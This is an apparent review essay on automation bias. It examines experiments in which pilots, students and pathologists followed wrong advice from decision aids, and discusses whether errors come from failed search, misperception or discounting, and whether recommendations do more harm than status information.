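Pilots in an emergency have less time to search than pilots avoiding a distant storm. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes a planner that Pritchett and T. L. Chen developed for airliners that must land quickly. In the first version, the pilot entered a list of actions, such as turns, descents and speed changes, and the program simulated the resulting flight path. The second version started with a complete plan that the pilot could accept, change or delete. Twelve airline pilots tried both versions, and paper charts alone, on a desktop simulator. They had 15 minutes to plan each approach before they took the controls.

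In the six ordinary emergencies each pilot faced, pilots found planning more laborious with the version that only tested their own plan than with charts, and they took longer to land. Landing times with the version that supplied a ready-made plan did not differ significantly from those with charts. Having to generate every step of a plan was evidently a heavy burden, which helps explain why designers want the computer to propose something.

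In a seventh emergency, the aircraft had lost an outboard aileron, one of the control surfaces that make it roll, and could no longer turn left as well. The planner wrongly treated right turns as the impaired ones and predicted the flight path on that basis. Each pilot flew this emergency with only one of the three tools. Of the eight who had a planner, four followed its route, and three of those four overshot the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. Two of the other eight pilots, four of whom had only charts, also overshot. Overshooting with the planner added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles compared with flights that did not use it.

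Cummings reports that pilots tended to follow the planner's route, but half of those who had a planner did not. Pritchett considered the sample too small for statistical analysis, and Fisher's test again gives a probability of about 15% for a difference this large in that direction by chance. The experiment is also a poor test of search, because the pilots may have had little evidence against the planner to find. They planned while an imaginary first officer flew the aircraft, so they could not feel how it turned until they had finished the plan.

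### A helicopter display that blamed the good engine

The other experiment in Pritchett's report is a better test because the instrument panel showed the contrary evidence throughout. Twelve US Army pilots flew a full-motion simulator of the UH-60 helicopter through 14 failures, with an extra screen that described each one. In the last failure, engine 1 was losing power and engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen reported a broken drive shaft on engine 2 and displayed an instruction to shut that engine down.

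A quick look at the instruments could have seemed to confirm the message, because engine 1 turns more slowly with either fault. The torque gauges, which show how much work each engine is doing, contradicted the message. A broken shaft would have given engine 2 the low torque reading, but engine 1 had it. To find this contradiction, the pilots had to keep checking after they saw a reading that fitted the message.

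Five pilots ignored the screen and dealt with the real fault. Four shut down the good engine without checking the message against the other instruments, and crashed. Two reduced power on the good engine, then noticed that the instruments did not support the message, and recovered. The last pilot also reduced power, then stopped and landed, saying that he "could not resolve the conflict".

All 12 had handled a similar loss of power correctly earlier in the session, on the opposite engine and with an accurate message on the screen, so ignorance of the procedure is unlikely to have caused the crashes. But nobody faced this fault without the screen, so it is uncertain how many errors the screen caused. The experimenters had also told some of the pilots that they could use the screen as their primary indicator of faults, which would have encouraged them to rely on it.

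In this simulator, being told what to do seems to have made some pilots check more. During the ordinary failures, pilots were less likely to say the screen had sped up their decision when it gave recovery instructions than when it gave a diagnosis and its implications for the aircraft. More of them said it had slowed them down, an answer that the question linked to time spent verifying.

### Counting the readings a full check requires

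The helicopter experiment did not measure how thoroughly each pilot checked. AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, makes this measurable. In the version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Now and then a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor fails, and an alarm comes on. The operator must identify which of nine possible faults has occurred and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to an icon that appears at random.

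An aid, again without machine learning, displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, but each of these is hidden until she clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings she opened between the alarm and her repair order.

They compare the log with a list of what a full check requires. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, and from that pattern they worked out the smallest set of readings that would settle the diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings and others need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two adjustments to the system, because two faults look alike until the operator intervenes. Her score is

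necessary checks made / necessary checks required

so someone who makes three of four necessary checks scores 75%. Even a small omission can matter. Suppose that only one of the four readings contradicts a wrong diagnosis, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. An operator who opens three will then miss the contradiction one time in four, however carefully she reads.

This measure largely answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed failure does not prove inadequate checking, because it compares what people looked at with a standard set in advance. But that standard is a complete check, which might not be worth the time when the aid is nearly perfect. In the 2012 experiment, the researchers dealt with this problem by explicitly telling participants to verify each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

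Two studies from 2008 used the task to test what happens when the aid's diagnosis is wrong. As Manzey and colleagues summarise them, 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, and 75% did so in the one by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. In both, the people who followed it had generally not checked it properly against the other information. Only a minority of those who had opened every necessary reading followed it. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, checked less thoroughly.

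The figures of 21% and 75% are too far apart to support a general estimate of how often people follow a wrong diagnosis. The link between incomplete checking and error is more informative, because it shows that most of these errors arose during the search, before the person had any contradiction to weigh. The link is partly built into the task, since an operator who doesn't open the decisive reading can avoid the error only by luck or suspicion. But if most people had opened every reading and still followed the aid, the log would have shown it.

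In the 2012 experiment, the 42 students who had an aid, all studying engineering, worked through three blocks of faults while the aid was right. They opened fewer and fewer readings that were useful but not essential, but the share of necessary checks they made stayed at about 93.5%, so they had learned to check more efficiently rather than failed to check. The share was lower when checking took more work, falling from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 93.1% for those with three or four readings and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid could also carry out the repair made the fewest necessary checks on the hardest faults. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments that would have distinguished between the two possible faults. The pattern fits Lyell and Coiera's idea of verification complexity, although the differences were small and these students knew that they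 were supposed to check.

A click shows only that a reading was on the screen. If participants left necessary readings closed, that is enough to explain why they missed the contradiction. But some participants in 2012 opened every necessary reading and still ordered the wrong repair, and the log doesn't explain why. They may have misread the values, looked at them without taking them in, or understood them and decided that the aid was more likely to be right.

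## Judgement: people see contrary evidence and still follow the aid

Suppose the computer wrongly reports an engine fire and the pilot shuts the engine down. She may never have looked at the temperature gauge, which is a failure of search. She may have seen that the gauge was normal but decided that the computer was more likely to be right, which psychologists call discounting. Or she may have looked at the gauge without taking in the reading, and so never noticed the conflict. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing.

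How much the pilot is to blame depends on which of these happened. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias when they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence, and see the strong form as an undue deference to the machine that compromises a person's duty to exercise her own judgement. A pilot who looks at the evidence without becoming aware of it does not clearly fit either form.

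### The engine-fire simulation

In the best-known case, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews in a flight simulator an engine problem. They compared two electronic checklists, neither of which used machine learning, with the traditional paper one. The automated display indicated a fault in one engine, while the ordinary instruments indicated a fault in the other. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one.

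Later writers often repeat these percentages, but the abstract of the 1992 paper does not contain them. The abstract also describes a further comparison, between crews who worked from memory and crews who read out each step, so a single pair of figures cannot summarise the experiment. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of crews. If three of four crews made the error with the automated checklist and one of four made it without, a difference that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

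Jovchevski and colleagues write that the pilots disregarded contradictory indicators, which sounds as if the pilots saw the evidence and discounted it. Mosier and colleagues instead described a failure of search. They concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on it, rather than on the instruments, to judge the aircraft's state. They concluded the same about asking crews to perform the steps from memory, so the problem may lie partly in making a procedure automatic, whether or not a computer is involved.

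Asking pilots afterwards what they saw doesn't settle whether they noticed the contrary evidence. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998), pilots of aircraft with electronic displays flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier recalls that pilots in this study and a 2001 successor justified shutting down an engine by citing several indicators that confirmed a fire, none of which had been present. She calls this phantom memory, and suggests that experience can make it worse by leading pilots to see what they expect to see. The pilots' accounts don't show whether they misperceived the panel at the time or filled in the memory later to fit what they had done.

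### Scenarios with both sources side by side

Skitka instead removed the need to search. Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and advised shutting that engine down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before continuing, the students had to answer questions to show that they understood what each source recommended.

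Each student then made 18 choices between the two engines, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. The lower levels were 50% and 80%, and Skitka's report gives the top level as 90% in some places and 99% in others. The nearest airport was sometimes close and sometimes far away. Skitka scored a choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Because the two sources had the same mix of reliabilities, someone with no preference for either would average zero.

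The average was 0.01. Students usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people do not discount instruments merely because a computer disagrees. She inferred that the commission errors in her simulator studies came from a failure to check, which she called short-circuited analysis.

The standard deviation of 0.35 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.09, so on average students followed the computer in 46% to 55% of choices. That rules out a large general preference for either source, but individual students did differ. Scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so a typical student sided with one source in 12 of the 18 choices and with the other in six.

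Two further versions tested another explanation, that people prefer acting to waiting. In the simulator, following a wrong directive always meant acting, whereas following the instruments often meant doing nothing. Skitka therefore varied which source called for action. In the car version, 69 students read that either the computer or the gauges had detected an engine fault, and chose between pulling over and driving home. In the nuclear version, 61 students chose whether to shut down a reactor that one source showed as overheating and the other as normal.

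The average preference for the computer was again close to zero, at −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. But students leaned towards whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor version, they followed the computer 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown (an average preference of 0.36) and the gauges 69% of the time when those indicated one (−0.38). This preference for action was stronger when a failure to act could release radioactivity. In the car version, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

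Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may be good sense. Suppose that an overheating reactor and a normal one are equally likely beforehand, that an 80% reliable source reports overheating, and that an independent, 90% reliable source reports nothing wrong. The chance that the reactor is overheating is then

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

A supervisor who faces a 31% chance of a radioactive release has good reason to shut down, even though the more reliable source indicates no problem. The same reasoning may explain some commission errors in other experiments. People who act on an aid's false fire warning might also have acted on an equally alarming gauge.

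### Students who opened every reading

Manzey and colleagues tested judgement in conditions closer to real work. They used the simulated life-support task, in which the operator has to click on a reading to see it. Fourteen of their 56 engineering students had no aid. The other 42 each had one of three rule-based aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of repair steps, and the third also offered to carry out the repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

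In the three aided groups of 14 students each, six, seven and five students followed the aid (43%, 50% and 36%). Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. A gap this large between aided and unaided students would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The differences between the three aids were not significant.

On the other 18 faults, aided students chose the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for unaided students. A correct diagnosis therefore raised the chance of a correct repair by about 9 percentage points, while the wrong one lowered it by 36, so gains and losses would balance if the aid were wrong about one time in five. Skitka's simulator study found the same threshold, but the match may be a coincidence because each student here received only one wrong diagnosis.

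In the two 2008 studies with this task, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully. In this study, 11 of the 18 students who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who rejected the diagnosis had not opened a significantly larger share of the needed readings. The students whose aid could carry out repairs spent the least time checking, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others.

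When the aid was right, both sets of students spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, those who rejected its diagnosis slowed down sharply, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues reasoned that a student who had noticed a contradiction would have paused over it, so students who did not pause had probably not noticed. This inference is plausible but not secure, because students who rejected the diagnosis also needed time to work out the real fault, and a student could notice an odd value and dismiss it quickly.

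A second experiment addressed this doubt. Eighty-eight students used the most automated of the three aids, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected it, then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked, and how the critical readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

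| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left a necessary reading closed | 7 | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |
| Of these, could not report the readings correctly | Not asked | 4 |
| Of these, reported the contradiction correctly | Not asked | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 11 |

Only one student in the second experiment clearly discounted the evidence, and he could not explain why. Three of the four with faulty recall said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the aid's diagnosis, only four had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

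Those three answers resemble the pilots' phantom memories and are hard to interpret for the same reason. A student might have read the low value correctly, overruled it, and then remembered a normal one. The students were questioned immediately, which left little time for their memories to change, but this could still have happened.

The experiment also tested the effect of having seen the aid fail. Of the 44 students who had seen it fail once at the start, two accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen a failure. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped and then recovered slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

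Students did not become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among those who had not seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis when it followed five correct ones, and three of 22 accepted it when it followed 20 correct ones. This is evidence against a simple version of learned carelessness, although a few hours in a laboratory may be too short for the habit to develop.

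### Reconciling the two sets of results

Skitka attributed commission errors to people not looking at the evidence, while Manzey and colleagues found that many people did look. The two findings are compatible. Skitka's questions made sure that every student understood the conflict between the aid and the evidence before choosing, which ruled out both failed search and looking without seeing. Her results therefore show that people rarely discount evidence once they have recognised it, but not which of the other two failures causes the errors in a simulator.

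The students in the life-support task had no such help and had to compare several values with a learned pattern while doing two other tasks. About half of those who went wrong had not opened everything, and in the second experiment most of the others seem not to have registered what they opened. Discounting contrary evidence was rare in both laboratories.

The scenarios may still understate how often people see contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. Students could read them at leisure, and the percentage next to each source practically specified how much weight to give it. A pilot has no such numbers, and could recognise a conflict but badly overestimate the computer's reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues think the results suggest that the strong bias they consider most troubling may be less common than commission errors in general. Even if people often follow wrong advice, that does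 not show that they knowingly deferred to it.

### How advice acts while a person is deciding

In the accounts so far, people either registered the contrary evidence or didn't. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, a 2021 study in *Psychological Science*, offers a more gradual account. In its experiment, 24 people judged whether aircraft would come closer together than the rules allow. Each made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate.

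The researchers explained these results with a model of evidence accumulation, in which a person keeps a running tally for each possible answer, here "conflict" and "no conflict". As she watches the aircraft, what she sees adds to the two tallies at different rates. She gives the answer whose tally reaches a threshold first, and the sooner it does, the faster she responds. The rates vary from one decision to the next, so the tally for the wrong answer sometimes reaches the threshold first.

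In the model that fitted the data, advice slowed the growth of the tally of evidence for the answer it contradicted. One alternative was that advice gave the recommended answer a head start, in which case strong enough advice might have carried that answer's tally over the threshold before the user had looked at the aircraft.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 100 points, the aircraft really are in conflict, and advice subtracts six points a second from the tally for the opposite answer.

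| Situation | "Conflict" tally | "No conflict" tally | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conflict, no advice | 20 a second | 12 a second | Conflict, after 5.0 seconds |
| Clear conflict, correct advice | 20 a second | 6 a second | Conflict, after 5.0 seconds |
| Clear conflict, wrong advice | 14 a second | 12 a second | Conflict, after 7.1 seconds |
| Unclear conflict, no advice | 16 a second | 12 a second | Conflict, after 6.3 seconds |
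| Unclear conflict, wrong advice | 10 a second | 12 a second | No conflict, after 8.3 seconds |

Correct advice widens the gap between the tallies, so random variation produces fewer errors. Wrong advice narrows the gap, so the person takes longer to answer correctly if the conflict is clear, and answers wrongly if it is unclear. According to the model, a person who doesn't look at the aircraft adds nothing to either tally and never reaches an answer, so people could not decide on the advice alone.

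This mechanism falls between discounting and looking without seeing. Contrary evidence still affects the judgement, but it builds up more slowly, and the person may not notice any conflict. The model also fits the timing in the life-support task, where the students who overcame the wrong advice slowed down.

However, the model describes people whose task was to look at the aircraft and who had made hundreds of similar decisions with an aid they knew to be fallible. An operator whose aid fails for the first time after working well for months may behave differently. She can also skip the evidence altogether, as the students who left readings closed did and the model's participants apparently did not.

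### How far an AI estimate moves a pathologist

In many jobs the answer is a quantity, so advice can shift a judgement partway without reversing it. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it more than it should. To look for anchoring with a modern AI aid, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view.

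The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose first estimate had been correct changed it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Reviews of other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimated 40%, the AI estimated 60% and she settled on 50%, she gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its estimate. The weight cannot be calculated this way when the AI agrees with her first estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the other two. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and time pressure increased the AI's weight. Experts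 with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring. Whether it is a bias depends on how accurate the AI is. If the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is systematically too high or low, the best weight for the AI is

expert's error variance / (expert's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the expert is typically wrong by 15 percentage points and the AI by 10, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. An expert who weighted the two equally would rely on the AI too little.

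The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI. An expert who overestimated an image the first time would probably give a lower figure on a second look, even if she ignored the AI. That figure would be closer to the truth, and so often closer to the AI's. Ordinary inconsistency may therefore account for part of the weight the experts appeared to give the AI's advice, and for part of the 7%. The study gives better evidence that AI advice helped these experts on average than of how much it distorted their judgement.

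### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Experiments usually require participants to answer, so they cannot show whether advice makes people answer when they should have held back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI language model, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

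The first experiment used the live model. Later ones varied the source of the advice, whether people had to ask for it, and whether money was at stake. When it was, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
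| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, and they were right less often. In Experiment 2, with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less often and improved the accuracy of those who had it, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

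These participants had no film to check, so the experiments provide little evidence about cross-checking. Those who remembered the detail could have rejected the advice, but the drop in accuracy suggests that some people followed it when they would otherwise have answered correctly. The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, although all those they tried failed on the hardest one.

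Holding back is useful when an aid may be wrong. The helicopter pilot who could not reconcile the screen with the gauges stopped and landed, and a doctor in a similar position can order another test. Someone already satisfied with a confident answer has no reason to do either.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. Their confidence figures allow a simpler explanation, that participants kept the same threshold but badly misjudged the advice. With ten cents to win or lose, answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a percentage, they had good reason to answer by their own estimate, though only 17% of their responses were correct.

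## Advice against information: icing, missile retargeting and command decisions

A computer that detects an engine fire can report the fire and leave the response to the crew, or it can also tell them to shut the engine down. Engineers call a display that describes the situation a status display, and one that recommends an action a command display. Of the four stages of automation, a status display helps with analysing information, and a command display also helps with choosing what to do. A designer who already has a diagnosis can usually add a recommendation with little extra work, and the recommendation saves a busy operator a step.

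Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, give a reason to expect that the extra help has a drawback. They use Jens Rasmussen's decision ladder, a diagram from the 1970s that shows the steps of a decision and what a person knows after each one. Going up the left side, the person is alerted and gathers information. At the top, they weigh the options and predict the consequences. Going down the right side, they choose a procedure and carry it out.

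A recommendation is a shortcut across the ladder. It takes the operator straight from the alert to an action, so she never learns what she would have learned from the skipped steps. Experts also take shortcuts, because they recognise a familiar situation. But when a computer supplies the shortcut, the decision may leave out any information that the operator has and the computer lacks.

On this argument, a wrong recommendation should do more harm than a wrong description, because it lets the operator skip more steps. But a trained operator who believes a wrong diagnosis may choose the wrong action herself, and then a wrong recommendation would do no more harm than the diagnosis.

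### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice on an aircraft disturbs the airflow and can make the wing or the tailplane stall. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. A tailplane stall usually requires almost the opposite, pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

Pilots often have little evidence of whether ice has formed on their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a warning system for icing, sent a survey to 6,407 regional airline pilots in the United States. Of the 386 who answered, 93% said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, may see nothing at night, and have to suspect ice before they look for it.

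Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two displays for this system. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that recommended a response, and the baseline group had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice.

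The aid's information was right 70% of the time. The engineers planned to detect ice with a neural network, but in this experiment the researchers controlled when the aid was wrong. The simulator reproduced the physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls. A pilot who received a wrong message could therefore feel evidence against it without opening a page or looking at a gauge.

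Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues report how often stalls occurred, apparently for the two displays combined.

| Condition | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Aid accurate | 18.08% |
| Aid inaccurate | 88.89% |

At 70% reliability, these rates imply an overall stall rate for aided pilots of

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% = 39.3%

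which is worse than the 30% for pilots with no aid. By the break-even formula, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to leave the number of stalls unchanged. This assumes that unaided pilots would have stalled equally often on the approaches where the aid was wrong. The assumption is fairly safe here, because the researchers chose when the aid failed.

Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, a difference the combined figures cannot show. It also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar and pilots had less knowledge of their own to check the message against. They concluded that designers of high-risk systems should prefer status displays unless they can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

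Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots who followed the recommendation although bodily cues contradicted it. But these pilots may not have knowingly overruled what they felt. The survey had found gaps and misconceptions in pilots' understanding of icing, so some may have felt the shaking without knowing which surface it indicated. They did get clear feedback, because a stall is hard to overlook, whereas Skitka's students could miss a red gauge and never find out.

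A pilot who has learned that an aid is right 70% of the time still doesn't know which of its messages to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, therefore tested a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

### Recommendations in a simulated command post

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared information with advice in a military setting, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. One aid organised information about the situation, and three others supported the decision itself to increasing degrees, up to recommending the best choice. Participants also made the decisions without any aid.

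Reliable aids shortened decision times. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, every form of aid improved performance when its output was accurate, but when the output was inaccurate, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid. The loss was greatest with the aid that recommended a single best choice.

The experiment also varied how reliable the aids were. At the higher reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. At the lower reliability, wrong output from the information aid did harm as well, even though that aid only described the situation. The icing experiment fits this pattern, since its aid was wrong nearly a third of the time and pilots did worse with either display when it was wrong.

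### Redirecting a missile in flight

In the icing and command experiments, a status display or an information aid could be wrong. Cummings and Guerlain instead kept the information accurate in both versions of their aid and varied only whether the computer also ranked the options. They were helping to design a control station for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that a controller can redirect after launch. If an enemy missile launcher is discovered during a strike, for example, the controller has to decide which missile to divert from its planned target to the launcher.

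The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. Checking by hand whether each had enough fuel and the right warhead would overwhelm a controller, but a computer can do it by fixed rules. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is harder to automate, because the controller may have information the algorithm doesn't account for. For example, an intelligence agency may have told the controller that another target is likely to appear soon, or the controller may know that one missile is losing its communications link.

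Both versions displayed a matrix with missiles in the rows and targets in the columns. If a missile could reach the new target, its cell contained the time left to redirect it. In the ranked version, each candidate also had a circle, shaded from white for a poor match to black for the best. The algorithm ranked candidates based on the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and its target, and how long the missile could loiter in the air. Cummings's 2004 paper describes a choice among 8 to 16 candidates, but the example in the original report ranks only three.

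The study tested a paper prototype with sixty-four systems engineering students. After about an hour and a half of training and a quiz on the symbols, which they all passed, each student made two decisions, one with the algorithm's ranking and one without. They listened to a spoken briefing, looked at a projected map and circled a missile on a printed sheet while another student timed them with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the briefing for the ranked decision included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

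Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and they took no longer when it was wrong than when it was right. But in the life-support task, students who rejected a wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply. The lack of a delay here could mean that few students noticed a conflict, but students who had understood the intelligence from the briefing might have rejected the top choice at once.

Having the ranking made no significant difference to the number of correct answers overall (p = 0.222). But that comparison combines students whose ranking was right with students whose ranking was wrong, so a correct ranking could have raised accuracy while a wrong one lowered it, leaving little overall difference.

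Students with a wrong ranking made more errors than students with a right one (p = 0.024). This is the study's main evidence for automation bias, but Cummings and Guerlain do not report how unaided students did on the same briefing. The students with a wrong ranking also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the matrix with intelligence that overrode it, and some of them might have chosen the wrong missile without any ranking. The statistical test is also meant for paired answers from the same people, whereas each student saw only one ranking.

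Cummings and Guerlain say that the test does not establish cause and effect. Because a mistake would misdirect a million-dollar weapon, they cautiously removed the ranking from the next prototype, in which the computer still found and displayed the candidates. They planned to reconsider the ranking after seeing how people made these decisions in a more realistic simulation.

### Where the recommendation made no detectable difference

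Manzey and colleagues found a different result in a 2012 experiment with a simulated life-support system. Students whose aid gave a diagnosis and also listed the repair steps, or offered to carry them out, were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than students whose aid gave only the diagnosis. The researchers had predicted that more automation would lead to more errors.

The groups of 14 were too small to rule that out. The observed error rate was 7 percentage points higher with the diagnosis and a list of actions than with the diagnosis alone, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 30 points lower to 44 points higher. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as many of the effects reported in automation research.

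The list of actions had little visible benefit either. Students ordered the right repair after an average of 28.5 seconds with the list and 28.3 seconds without it, and they kept oxygen within its limits about equally well either way. But the aid that could do the work itself cut the time to a correct repair order to 20.9 seconds.

Lorenz, Di Nocera, Röttger and Parasuraman (2002) got a more surprising result with an earlier version of the task. They compared an aid that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions with one that also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses and coped better by hand after the automation failed completely.

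Manzey and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. People had to veto within a fixed interval, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and performance also changed a good deal with practice. Their own experiment suggests the opposite on both counts. Students whose aid could carry out repairs spent significantly less time checking than students whose aid gave only a diagnosis. When the aid was taken away, the students who had used the repair aid controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start, while students with the other two aids had improved considerably.

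### What could explain the conflict

These experiments did not all add the same thing to an aid.

| Experiment | Simpler aid | More automated aid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Location of the ice | Recommended response | Wrong output did more harm with the recommendation |
| Command and control | Organised information | Recommended decision | Wrong output did more harm with the recommendation, at the higher reliability |
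| Missile retargeting | Candidates without a ranking | Candidates with a ranking | Faster decisions, and more errors when the ranking was wrong than when it was right |
| Life support, 2012 | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and list of actions | No significant difference in acceptance of a wrong diagnosis |
| Life support, 2002 | Diagnosis and recommended actions | The same, but the aid acts unless vetoed | More time spent cross-checking with the more automated aid |

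The 2002 life-support experiment does not really contradict the icing experiment. Everyone in it received a recommendation, so it compares an aid that advises with one that also acts. Someone who no longer has to carry out the repair has more time to examine the diagnosis, and may have more reason to, because the machine will act on it unless she intervenes.

The 2012 experiment is a closer comparison, but the students already knew most of what was in its list of actions. They had spent a 4.5-hour session learning the faults and the procedure for each, and had passed a test on them. Once they believed the diagnosis, they knew which repair to order. The error was in the diagnosis, which all three aids supplied, so the list could do little further harm.

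The location of the ice also implies a response, but a pilot who has rarely or never met tailplane ice may have to think about which response is needed. That pause gives her a chance to notice that the aircraft's behaviour does not match the display. A command display removes the pause, which would explain why wrong information did more harm both with the command display and with unfamiliar icing, although the experiment did not test this directly.

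Urgency may also matter. The life-support students took nearly half a minute over each fault, and the experimenters had told them to verify every diagnosis. A pilot close to a stall has only seconds and cannot wait to finish checking before she responds. But the answers of the army pilots in Pritchett's helicopter simulator suggested that people do not always take a recommendation as permission to skip the check.

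The number of failures also differed. The aid in the icing experiment was wrong on about three approaches in ten, while each student in the 2012 life-support study received one wrong diagnosis. Repeated failures make an experiment more likely to detect a difference between displays, but less like ordinary service, where an aid that was wrong so often would not stay in use for long.

The evidence that advice does more harm than information therefore comes mainly from the icing and command experiments. It is strongest for situations where people must act quickly and do not already know how to respond to a diagnosis.

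### When a recommendation is worth showing

Even if a wrong recommendation does extra harm, the time it saves may be worth more. The comparison should be with the same display without the recommendation, since the operator would have the information either way. Write r for the recommendation's reliability, h for the rise in the error rate when it is wrong, and g for the fall in the error rate when it is right. The recommendation then adds

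(1 − r) × h − r × g

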